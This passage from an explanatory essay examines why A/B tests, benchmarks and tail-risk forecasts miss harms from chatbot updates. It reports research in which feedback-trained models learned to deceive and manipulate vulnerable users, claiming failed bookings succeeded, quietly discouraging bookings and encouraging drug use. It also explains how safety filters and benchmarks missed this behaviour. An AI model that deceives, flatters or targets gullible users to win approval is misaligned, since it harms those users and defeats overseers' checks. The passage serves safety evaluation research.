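$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

An arm is one of the two groups, $p$ is the rate of the outcome, and $d$ is the difference the developer wants to detect. With this rule, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size (its statistical power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The 16 comes from rounding up 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the power.

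With a return rate of 50 percent, detecting the overall fall of 0.03 points takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.0003², or about 44 million users per arm. Both arms together would include nearly a fifth of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. If the developer could test only the affected users, the fall would be 20 points, and detecting it would take 16 × 0.25 / 0.2², or 100 users per arm. A random sample of about 67,000 users per arm would include roughly 100 affected users.

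If a group makes up a share $q$ of all users, averaging over everyone multiplies the measured effect by $q$. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so testing everyone takes $1/q^2$ times as many people as testing the group alone. Finding enough group members among ordinary users means screening only $1/q$ times as many. Halving the group's share therefore quadruples the number of users needed to test everyone, but only doubles the number that must be screened to test the group alone.

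The 44 million figure is the favorable case, because it assumes the update has no effect on everyone else. If the update raises their return rate by 2 points, the overall change is +1.97 points instead of +2. A larger test would measure the +1.97 more precisely, but it would give nobody a reason to suspect that the change should have been higher.

Companies that run online experiments have a standard remedy for dilution called triggered analysis, which includes only the users a change affected (*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, 2018). If a shop redesigns its checkout page, for instance, it can leave out everyone who never opened that page. This doesn't work for a new chatbot model, which affects every user because it writes every response they get.

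The developer needs to define the group it compares using information it had before the test began. If it includes only users who mention suicide during the test, the new version can influence who is included. For example, a warmer model may lead more people to confide in it. The users who mention suicide to each version are then no longer alike, and random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison between them.

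### Whether subgroup analysis solves the problem

The figure of 100 users per arm is a strong reason to test vulnerable users separately. When a developer knows which group may be harmed and can identify its members, subgroup analysis can detect harm that would be practically invisible in the overall average. It also has drawbacks, some more serious than others.

Testing many subgroups produces false alarms. If an update affects nobody and the developer tests 20 independent subgroups, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Chance can also hide a real effect. *Current misconception 3* recounts an example from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 heart attack patients. Within a month, 804 patients died in the aspirin group and 1,016 in the placebo group, a clear benefit. To show how unreliable subgroups can be, the researchers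 divided the patients by astrological sign. Aspirin seemed useless for those born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo, but it seemed to halve mortality among Capricorns.

This problem is manageable when the harm is large. A developer that checks 100 subgroups can lower the allowed false-alarm chance for each from 5 percent to 0.05 percent. Detecting the 20-point fall then takes about 230 affected users per arm instead of 100. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* takes a less strict approach and controls the expected proportion of false alarms among flagged subgroups. The developer can also repeat the test on new users from a flagged group, which would quickly have shown that the Libra and Gemini result was a false alarm.

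Privacy is a harder problem, because to test people at risk of suicide separately, a developer has to record who they are or at least infer it from their conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a limited record of this kind. A model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of risk, for ChatGPT to consider in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Using them to sort people for product experiments would stretch that purpose, and many users would probably object.

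Any method of inferring which users are vulnerable makes mistakes, and these dilute the effect again. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90 percent of the 0.15 percent of users at risk and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Only about 12 percent of flagged users are at risk, so the 20-point fall shrinks to 2.4 points within the flagged group. Detecting it takes about 7,000 flagged users per arm, drawn from roughly 620,000 unscreened users. That is nine times as many unscreened users as perfect knowledge would require, but far fewer than the 44 million needed without identifying who is at risk, so even a mediocre classifier helps a lot.

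Offline evaluations can avoid the privacy problem by using fictional people. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on problems such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

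The generic ratings averaged about 5, or "safe". The same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when rated for highly vulnerable clients, and 5 to 6 when rated for clients with low vulnerability. Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the client to the prompt, so that the chatbot could adapt its advice. They tried both the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention and the facts that professionals considered most relevant, but neither set fully closed the gap. The study was exploratory, and the researchers did not formally check the language model's ratings against human ones, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But a benchmark that reports one score for a generic user would not show the gap at all.

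The hardest problem is vulnerability that nobody knows about. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports a suit over a 15-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The plaintiffs' lawyers say he was healthy and had no history of mental health issues. No court has established what caused his death. If their description is accurate, a split by mental health history would have placed him among low-risk users, and a split by age would have grouped him with every other teenager. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued After Family Claims ChatGPT 'Enabled' Murder-Suicide in US Case* mentions earlier suits that also involve people with no known condition. A developer can't pick out these users in advance, and waiting until they show signs of distress brings back the problem that the new version itself affects who is in each group.

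### Benefits to a minority disappear too

A protection that helps in only a few conversations can look useless when its effect is averaged over all of them. OpenAI tested its safety summaries on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, with warning signs spread over several chats. The summaries improved safe-response performance in GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in harm-to-others cases. In everyday chats, OpenAI found "no meaningful user preference" between responses with and without the summaries.

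OpenAI wanted that second result because it was checking that the summaries did not make ordinary conversations worse. But for a company that chose features by average preference, the same result would be a reason not to add the summaries. If an engineer later removed them to save computing costs, a preference test in everyday chats would presumably again find no difference, and the removal would look harmless even though it took away the protection.

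The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. OpenAI reports relative improvements without giving the rates of safe responses before and after. It measured these improvements on its own simulated cases, so they do not show how many real users got a better answer. The summaries seem fairly accurate, with average scores of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations.

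### People outside the test

Every quantity so far, including the FNA, describes outcomes only for users. The data leave out people who never open the chatbot, however much another person's conversation with it affects them.

Events on X in the winter of 2025–26 show how large this omission can be. Users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which used a broader definition, put the number of sexualized images at just over three million, including more than 23,000 of children.

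During the same period, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, which may explain only part of the increase. The engagement figure did not come from an A/B test, but if X had run one on Grok's image editing, it would have counted the people making the requests as active users and left out most of the women in the photographs. Some of those women did use X, and their distress might have reduced their activity. If they were in the group without the feature, that drop would have made the feature look better by comparison.

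Several lawsuits make similar claims about individual victims. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT kept the son engaged for hours at a time and reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists other suits, including one by the widow of a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. These are allegations, and ChatGPT's role is in dispute. But if the Adams complaint is accurate, an engagement metric would have counted the son's long sessions as a success and missed the harm to his mother.

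Experiments have detected a milder form of this harm by asking users how they intend to treat other people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. About 800 people read responses to a hypothetical dispute, and another 800 discussed a real conflict of their own. Participants with the sycophantic version were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 percent in the hypothetical study and 10 percent in the live one, although they rated its responses more highly. Those responses were also less likely to mention the other person.

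Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions, not their later actions, and did not contact the friends or relatives on the other side of the conflicts. Still, their design shows that a user-level experiment can find signs of harm to other people if it measures an outcome that concerns them. A developer could also grade a sample of conversations from each arm of an A/B test for encouragement to deceive, humiliate or hurt someone else. Journalists and campaigners could count the Grok images themselves because the images were public. X's restrictions on the public Grok account did not extend to Grok's app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

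## Rare severe failures and the size of a test

A developer can look for the right kind of harm and still miss it, because a test may include too few conversations for a rare failure to occur. Suppose a developer grades 10,000 conversations with a new chatbot model and finds no severe failures. The true failure rate may be zero, or it may be so low that no failure happened to occur in those 10,000 conversations.

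### What a clean test rules out

Let $p$ be the chance that a conversation contains the failure. If conversations are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual 95 percent standard, the highest rate that the developer can't rule out is the one that would produce a clean test 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

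$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

After 10,000 clean conversations, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten million conversations would contain 3,000 severe failures. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the developer would need three million clean conversations.

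The 3,000 is a bound, not an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds in further calculations to be conservative can backfire. For example, if one model had no failures in 10,000 conversations and another had none in 1,000, the second model's bound is ten times higher, although there is no evidence that it is more dangerous. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar paradox in drug safety, where the rule can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect.

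The bound also depends on what $n$ counts. If only 100 of the 10,000 conversations involve a user in crisis, the developer can rule out only failure rates above 3 percent in such conversations. If the 10,000 conversations come from 500 people and the failure depends mostly on who the user is, the effective sample is closer to 500. The rule also assumes that the developer would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that whenever a study reports zero harms, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

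### Comparing two versions

An A/B test needs far more data, because the developer has to tell one small rate from another. Suppose that the old version seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 and the new version harms 2. The sample-size rule from the previous section applies, with $p$ as the average of the two rates and $d$ as the difference between them:

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.000015}{0.00001^2} = 2.4 \text{ million users per arm}$$

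A test of this size, which has 80 percent power, would include about 24 harmed users in the old arm and 48 in the new one. With 100,000 users per arm, the expected numbers would be 1 and 2, and in about 39 percent of such tests the new version would, by chance, harm no more users than the old one. Yet across 500 million users, the doubling would mean 5,000 more people harmed.

The 2.4 million figure also assumes that the developer records every harmed user and nobody else. If it records only half of them, it needs 4.8 million users per arm. False alarms increase the number much more. If an automated grader catches every harmed user but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, the developer has to distinguish about 101 flagged users per 100,000 from about 102, which takes roughly 160 million users per arm. Human review can solve much of this problem. In a test with 2.4 million users per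 arm, the grader would flag about 2,400 users in each arm, and reviewers could check them all.

*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) shows that when a condition is very rare, false alarms reduce the reliability of a positive result far more than missed cases do. If a condition affects one person in 250,000, and a test catches every case but gives one false alarm per 13,000 people, only 4.9 percent of its positive results are correct. If the test also missed a tenth of the true cases, that share would fall only to 4.5 percent.

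### Why severity needs its own measure

A mean rating gives a catastrophic reply the same weight as any other bad one. Suppose raters score replies from 1 to 5. A recipe that doesn't work gets a 1, and so does a reply that persuades a user not to call an ambulance. In a sample of 100,000 replies, suppose the new version gives 25 replies as dangerous as the second one, where the old version would have earned a 5 each time. These lower the total score by 100 points. If 100 other replies improve from 3 to 4, the total rises by 100 points and the mean doesn't change.

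The developer could give severe failures more weight, for example by counting the ambulance reply as 10,000 ordinary bad ones. This would reflect how much the failure matters, but someone has to choose the number, and the weighted average would be very unstable. If such a reply occurs once in 100,000, a test of 10,000 replies has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. The weight then has no effect, but if even one such reply does occur, it dominates the result.

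Reporting severe failures separately avoids hiding them in an average. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) argues that measures of safety should relate the severity of a behavior to its probability. The paper estimates the chance that a reply reaches a given level of severity, so a developer could set a separate limit on that chance for each level. But an ordinary test has the fewest examples at the most severe levels.

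### Forecasting from near misses

A graded reply either contains the failure or doesn't, so a thousand clean replies look the same whether or not the model came close to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mainly by researchers at Anthropic, gets more information from each query by using its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the behavior in question. A developer can estimate this by running the query many times. If 3 of 1,000 replies contain the behavior, the estimate is 0.3 percent, even though a single reply would probably have looked safe.

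The riskiest queries in a large deployment will usually be riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much riskier by looking at how quickly the risk rises among the top test queries. In this invented example, the developer has tested 1,000 queries:

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability, at least | $-\log_{10}$ of the probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Measured |
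| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 180 | 2.25 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 49 | 1.69 | Forecast |

The third column falls from 4 in the first row to 3 in the second. The forecast assumes that every further tenfold increase in the number of queries again reduces it to three-quarters of its previous value.

More formally, each query with elicitation probability $p$ gets a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score higher than $\psi$, then among the highest scores

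$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. This is a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives some reason to expect it. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ deployment queries, they extend the line to the score that one query in $n$ would exceed and convert that score back into a probability.

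They tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. For two Claude models and their base versions, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecast depends mostly on ordinary queries.

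The extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, while the simpler method was too low in 72 percent. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

The misses could be very large, though. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. These were mostly errors about tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. But a developer that expects billions of queries needs to estimate tiny probabilities fairly accurately.

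Small risks can also add up even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. When Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for the simpler method.

They also tested a less adversarial case, using 100,000 system prompts that set up a Claude model as an assistant in areas such as sales and medicine. They asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist being taken offline. Forecasts of its highest probability of picking the bad option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in open-ended conversations.

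### Measuring small probabilities more cheaply

Running every query thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so in most of their misuse experiments Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence or a key word within it. This is quick, but it misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 replies per query. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 percent.

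Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, developed a cheaper way to do this kind of sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample replies from this altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a particular harmful reply 1 time in 10 and the original gives it 1 time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Over $k$ sampled replies $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the estimate is

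$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the grader considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. By contrast, 500 replies from the original model would have a 95 percent chance of containing no failure at all. The method requires access to the model's internals, which its developer has.

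Angell and colleagues also show that testing one reply per question can miss most of the questions a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful questions to several small open models without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when the researchers took one reply to each. After 10,000 replies per question, it had answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once.

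The chance of a harmful answer also depended heavily on wording. The researchers had another model rephrase each question 25 times, without trying to make it more effective as an attack. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, the chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and 1 in 700 with the worst rewording. A benchmark with one wording of each question can therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of how often a model will answer harmfully when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

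Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, with good results. Their test was easier than the one in Jones and colleagues' study because they forecast from 30 percent of the rephrased questions to the other 70 percent, a set little more than twice as large, and a random split could put versions of the same question in both parts.

A user can also send the same query many times. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of producing a failure, the chance of at least one in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 1 in 1,000 failure has a 63 percent chance of occurring within 1,000 attempts. Researchers often test a few attempts per prompt, then extend a straight line on a logarithmic graph to predict the chance of a failure over many attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows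 that these predictions can be poor because the trend in early attempts may not continue. Its method instead estimates how $p$ varies across prompts and takes more samples from prompts that rarely produce a failure. The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not cover a user who learns from each refusal.

### When the forecasts fail

All of these estimates depend on a reliable grader. If a grader wrongly flags 1 reply in 1,000, a query that never produces the behavior will appear to have an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent, and smaller risks will be hard to tell from errors. In their repeated-sampling test, Jones and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained a certain key word, so a refusal that mentioned the word would presumably have counted too. Angell and colleagues used language models as graders and acknowledge that these graders make mistakes and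 might miss harm produced by a capable misaligned model.

The forecasts also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries between test and deployment. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. A beta test can make the sample more realistic, but it can't include uses that people haven't thought of yet.

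*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proves that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme risk scores. Even if a developer's test prompts broadly resemble real traffic, they may therefore leave out the dangerous prompts.

Even a random sample of real traffic can leave out the most dangerous kind of query. Suppose this kind makes up 1 in 5,000 queries. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about 18. If the test contains none, the developer will fit its line only to safer queries. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behavior on common queries carries little information about its behavior on the rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for their absence from the test.

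They found large errors with real prompts too. They took messages from real users that a public dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others. That forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only eight times larger.

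This is much worse than the 34 percent rate of underestimates that Jones and colleagues reported, possibly because a single model wrote all their misuse queries from a standard instruction, which probably made the queries more alike than messages from thousands of people. Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to other measures of real conversations, such as reply length and toxicity, and those forecasts were too high on average, perhaps because these scores have a ceiling. For offensive words, the average forecast was too low with test sets of 1,000 prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer can't rely on a fixed safety margin if it doesn't know which way the forecast is likely to err.

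Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. They tried this on a small model instructed to keep a password secret. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. When they left out a safeguard, the forecasts still improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. They have not tested the approach on models with more than 8 billion parameters, and the models behind leading chatbots are much larger than that.

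### Searching for failures directly

In adversarial testing, human red-teamers or automated programs search for prompts that make the model fail, and repeatedly revise the ones that come close. If a failure occurs once in ten million ordinary conversations, a developer would need to grade about 30 million random conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A tester who suspects where the weakness is might find it in an afternoon, and one example may be enough to start fixing it.

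The developer cannot learn from the search how often the failure will happen to users. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the 5 percent success rate applies only to those attacks, and real users may send similar messages every minute or never. Jones and colleagues note that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. If 10,000 attacks all fail, the developer still can't use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use, because the attacks are not a random sample of conversations.

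Forecasting can still make the search more efficient. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheap model and a more expensive one for writing attacks on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer forecasting because deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous even during a test.

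Eshra and colleagues search for severe failures and estimate how often they occur. They start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate variations that are at least as severe, and repeat the process, recording the share of prompts kept in each round. If every round keeps the worst tenth, the prompts that remain after three rounds represent the worst 1 in 1,000 of the original distribution. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often models produce extremely long replies. Because the prompts come from a mathematical procedure rather than from users, they present the results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as rates to expect after release. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with an unreleased model, starts from a more realistic mix of prompts, but they note that it loses precision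 when failures are very rare.

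## When users approve of harmful responses

Grading more conversations gives a better estimate of a rare failure when the developer counts failures. But many tests count approval, and users sometimes approve of a response that harms them. Approval then rises with the harm, and a larger test makes the developer more certain of the wrong conclusion.

### Why a larger test makes the error worse

Suppose that in 5 percent of conversations a user describes a bad plan, such as putting all their savings into a friend's failing restaurant. The old version of the chatbot points out the risk, and 60 percent of these users approve of its answer. The new version praises the plan, and 80 percent approve. In all other conversations, both versions get 70 percent approval. Overall approval is 69.5 percent for the old version and 70.5 percent for the new one.

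With $n$ conversations per arm, the standard error of the measured difference is about $\sqrt{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3/n}$, so random error shrinks as the test grows:

| Conversations per arm | Typical 95 percent interval for the new version's lead | Chance that the test finds the new version significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.3 to +2.3 points | 34% |
| 100,000 | +0.6 to +1.4 points | 99.8% |
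| 1,000,000 | +0.9 to +1.1 points | Practically 100% |

With 10,000 conversations per arm, the developer will probably see no clear difference and may keep the old version. With 100,000, it will almost certainly prefer the version that endorses bad plans. The test measures approval correctly in both cases, but it is a mistake to treat approval as a measure of benefit.

Subgroup analysis can reveal a harm that lowers the measured outcome, but here it can be misleading. A developer that looked only at users with bad plans would see their approval rise by 20 points and might conclude that these users had benefited most from the update.

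Users may also approve of a false report of success. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a table, and the restaurant's system returns an error that the user can't see. If the chatbot reports the error, the disappointed user may click thumbs-down. If it claims to have booked the table, the pleased user clicks thumbs-up before arriving at the restaurant. A second rating the next day would expose the lie. It might not expose flattery, because a user who sends an angry message after a chatbot encourages it may blame the recipient for what happens next.

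### Training a model on simulated approval

Approval can also teach a model to behave this way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this before OpenAI added a thumbs-up reward signal to GPT-4o. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training, and trained it separately in four settings:

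| Setting | What the simulated user brought | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or hurt someone | Encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a reservation, which always failed out of the user's sight | Claim success, or cast doubt on whether to book |
| Action advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as skipping medication | Leave out the risks, so that the user was more likely to do it |
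| Political questions | A question that revealed the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Each round of training began with conversations between the current model and users played by a second language model, which also rated the responses from 1 to 10 from each user's point of view. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make responses like those in the first group more likely and responses like those in the second less likely. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only these two labels, whereas many other methods need two answers to the same prompt. The updated model was used in the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

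The original model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some cases of action advice. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The model learned it without being shown examples. Its answers varied at random, and training amplified the variations that earned higher ratings.

### When only 2 percent of users reward harm

In the first experiments, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning the model could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy setting, because many real users would probably prefer a difficult truth. They therefore mixed gameable users with others who rewarded good advice. The model received notes about each user, as if from a chatbot's memory, that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

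Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and give everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, it received the same message from a man who had yelled at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, with two different sets of notes about him. When the notes described him as independent, the model offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When the notes described him as gullible, it blamed his "weak and incompetent" staff and family and urged him to assert his dominance.

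Such a model would do well in an A/B test, because 98 percent of users would be about as satisfied as before and the other 2 percent would be more satisfied.

The share of gameable users barely affected how badly the model treated them. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, the researchers suggest that the number of examples may matter more than their share. They point out that a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5 percent of its training data is about Paris. If they are right, a popular chatbot could learn to exploit a very small minority of its users, because even that minority would supply plenty of examples.

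The model also learned to target gameable users without an obvious cue such as the word "gullible". Half the users in the follow-up experiments were gameable. In one experiment, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behavior faster than with the original notes. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how the conversation continued. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent with the others. The researchers expect these rates to depend on the mix of users, because when a model can't identify the kind of user, it gets the most reward by treating them as the more common kind.

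### What the benchmarks detected

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on three public benchmarks. The first asks quiz questions and checks how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the answers. The second checks how much a user's stated feelings about a poem, argument or mathematical solution change the model's feedback on it. The third measures how often a model produces at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts at the same unfinished sentence. Lower scores are better. The 2025 conference version of the paper gives these results:

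| Model | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2 percent gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

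The benchmarks give some warning about the political model and the therapy model trained only on gameable users, but none about the model that singled out 2 percent of users, which scored slightly better than the original model. The action-advice model's sycophancy scores improved while it learned to push users toward harmful choices.

Quiz questions and unfinished sentences don't contain the cue that triggers the behavior. In a comment below the forum post, one of the researchers guessed that adding notes about a gullible user to the benchmark prompts would produce much worse scores, but they had not tried it. Asking the model directly would not have helped much either. A therapy model trained with 10 percent gameable users answered that recommending substance use is never excusable, but it still recommended methamphetamine to a gameable user.

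The researchers also had this model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, so this is poor evidence about the model's motives. But it suggests that a developer who looked for openly harmful intentions in the reasoning would usually find none.

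### What the countermeasures achieved

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, harmful behavior in the therapy setting fell only slightly, although the benchmark scores improved a great deal. A developer that relied on the table above would pick this model as the safest of the seven.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting, and it failed in two ways.

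In the therapy setting, the filter detected most harmful conversations, and by the end of training it removed almost all of them. But the model learned from the conversations that got through. Among these, slightly more indulgent answers earned higher ratings than cautious ones, and the model extrapolated from that pattern to extreme encouragement. The filter could still be useful after training, to block harmful answers before they reach users.

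In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, so the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. When the booking system failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the model did not mention the error and suggested that a whole weekend of subtitles might be tiring. The filter often missed this kind of nudging, although the researchers had explicitly instructed it to look for hidden errors.

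### How far the simulation can be trusted

All the users in these experiments were simulated. The researchers instructed a language model to rate answers as a gameable user would, so the reward for harmful behavior was built in. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking system that always fails and harmful choices that reliably turn out to be pleasant. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a small minority of real users giving such feedback would be enough to produce the harmful behavior.

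That argument is reasonable, but it leaves out other differences from commercial practice. For example, OpenAI's other reward signals may limit harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. Leading chatbots, however, are much larger and have had more safety training. The study shows that training on user approval can teach a model to target vulnerable users and that common benchmarks can miss it, but it can't show how often this happens in products.

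### What happens when people use a sycophantic chatbot

Experiments with people can show whether they approve of responses that affect them badly. In the first two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants approved of such responses. Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment in the version they published in *Science* in March 2026, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. All were fluent English speakers in the United States, and their average age was 38.

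In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the person who posted to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken their side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the person's actions or disapproved of them. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the remaining experiment, the live chat, participants discussed their own conflict for eight turns.

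The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
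| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

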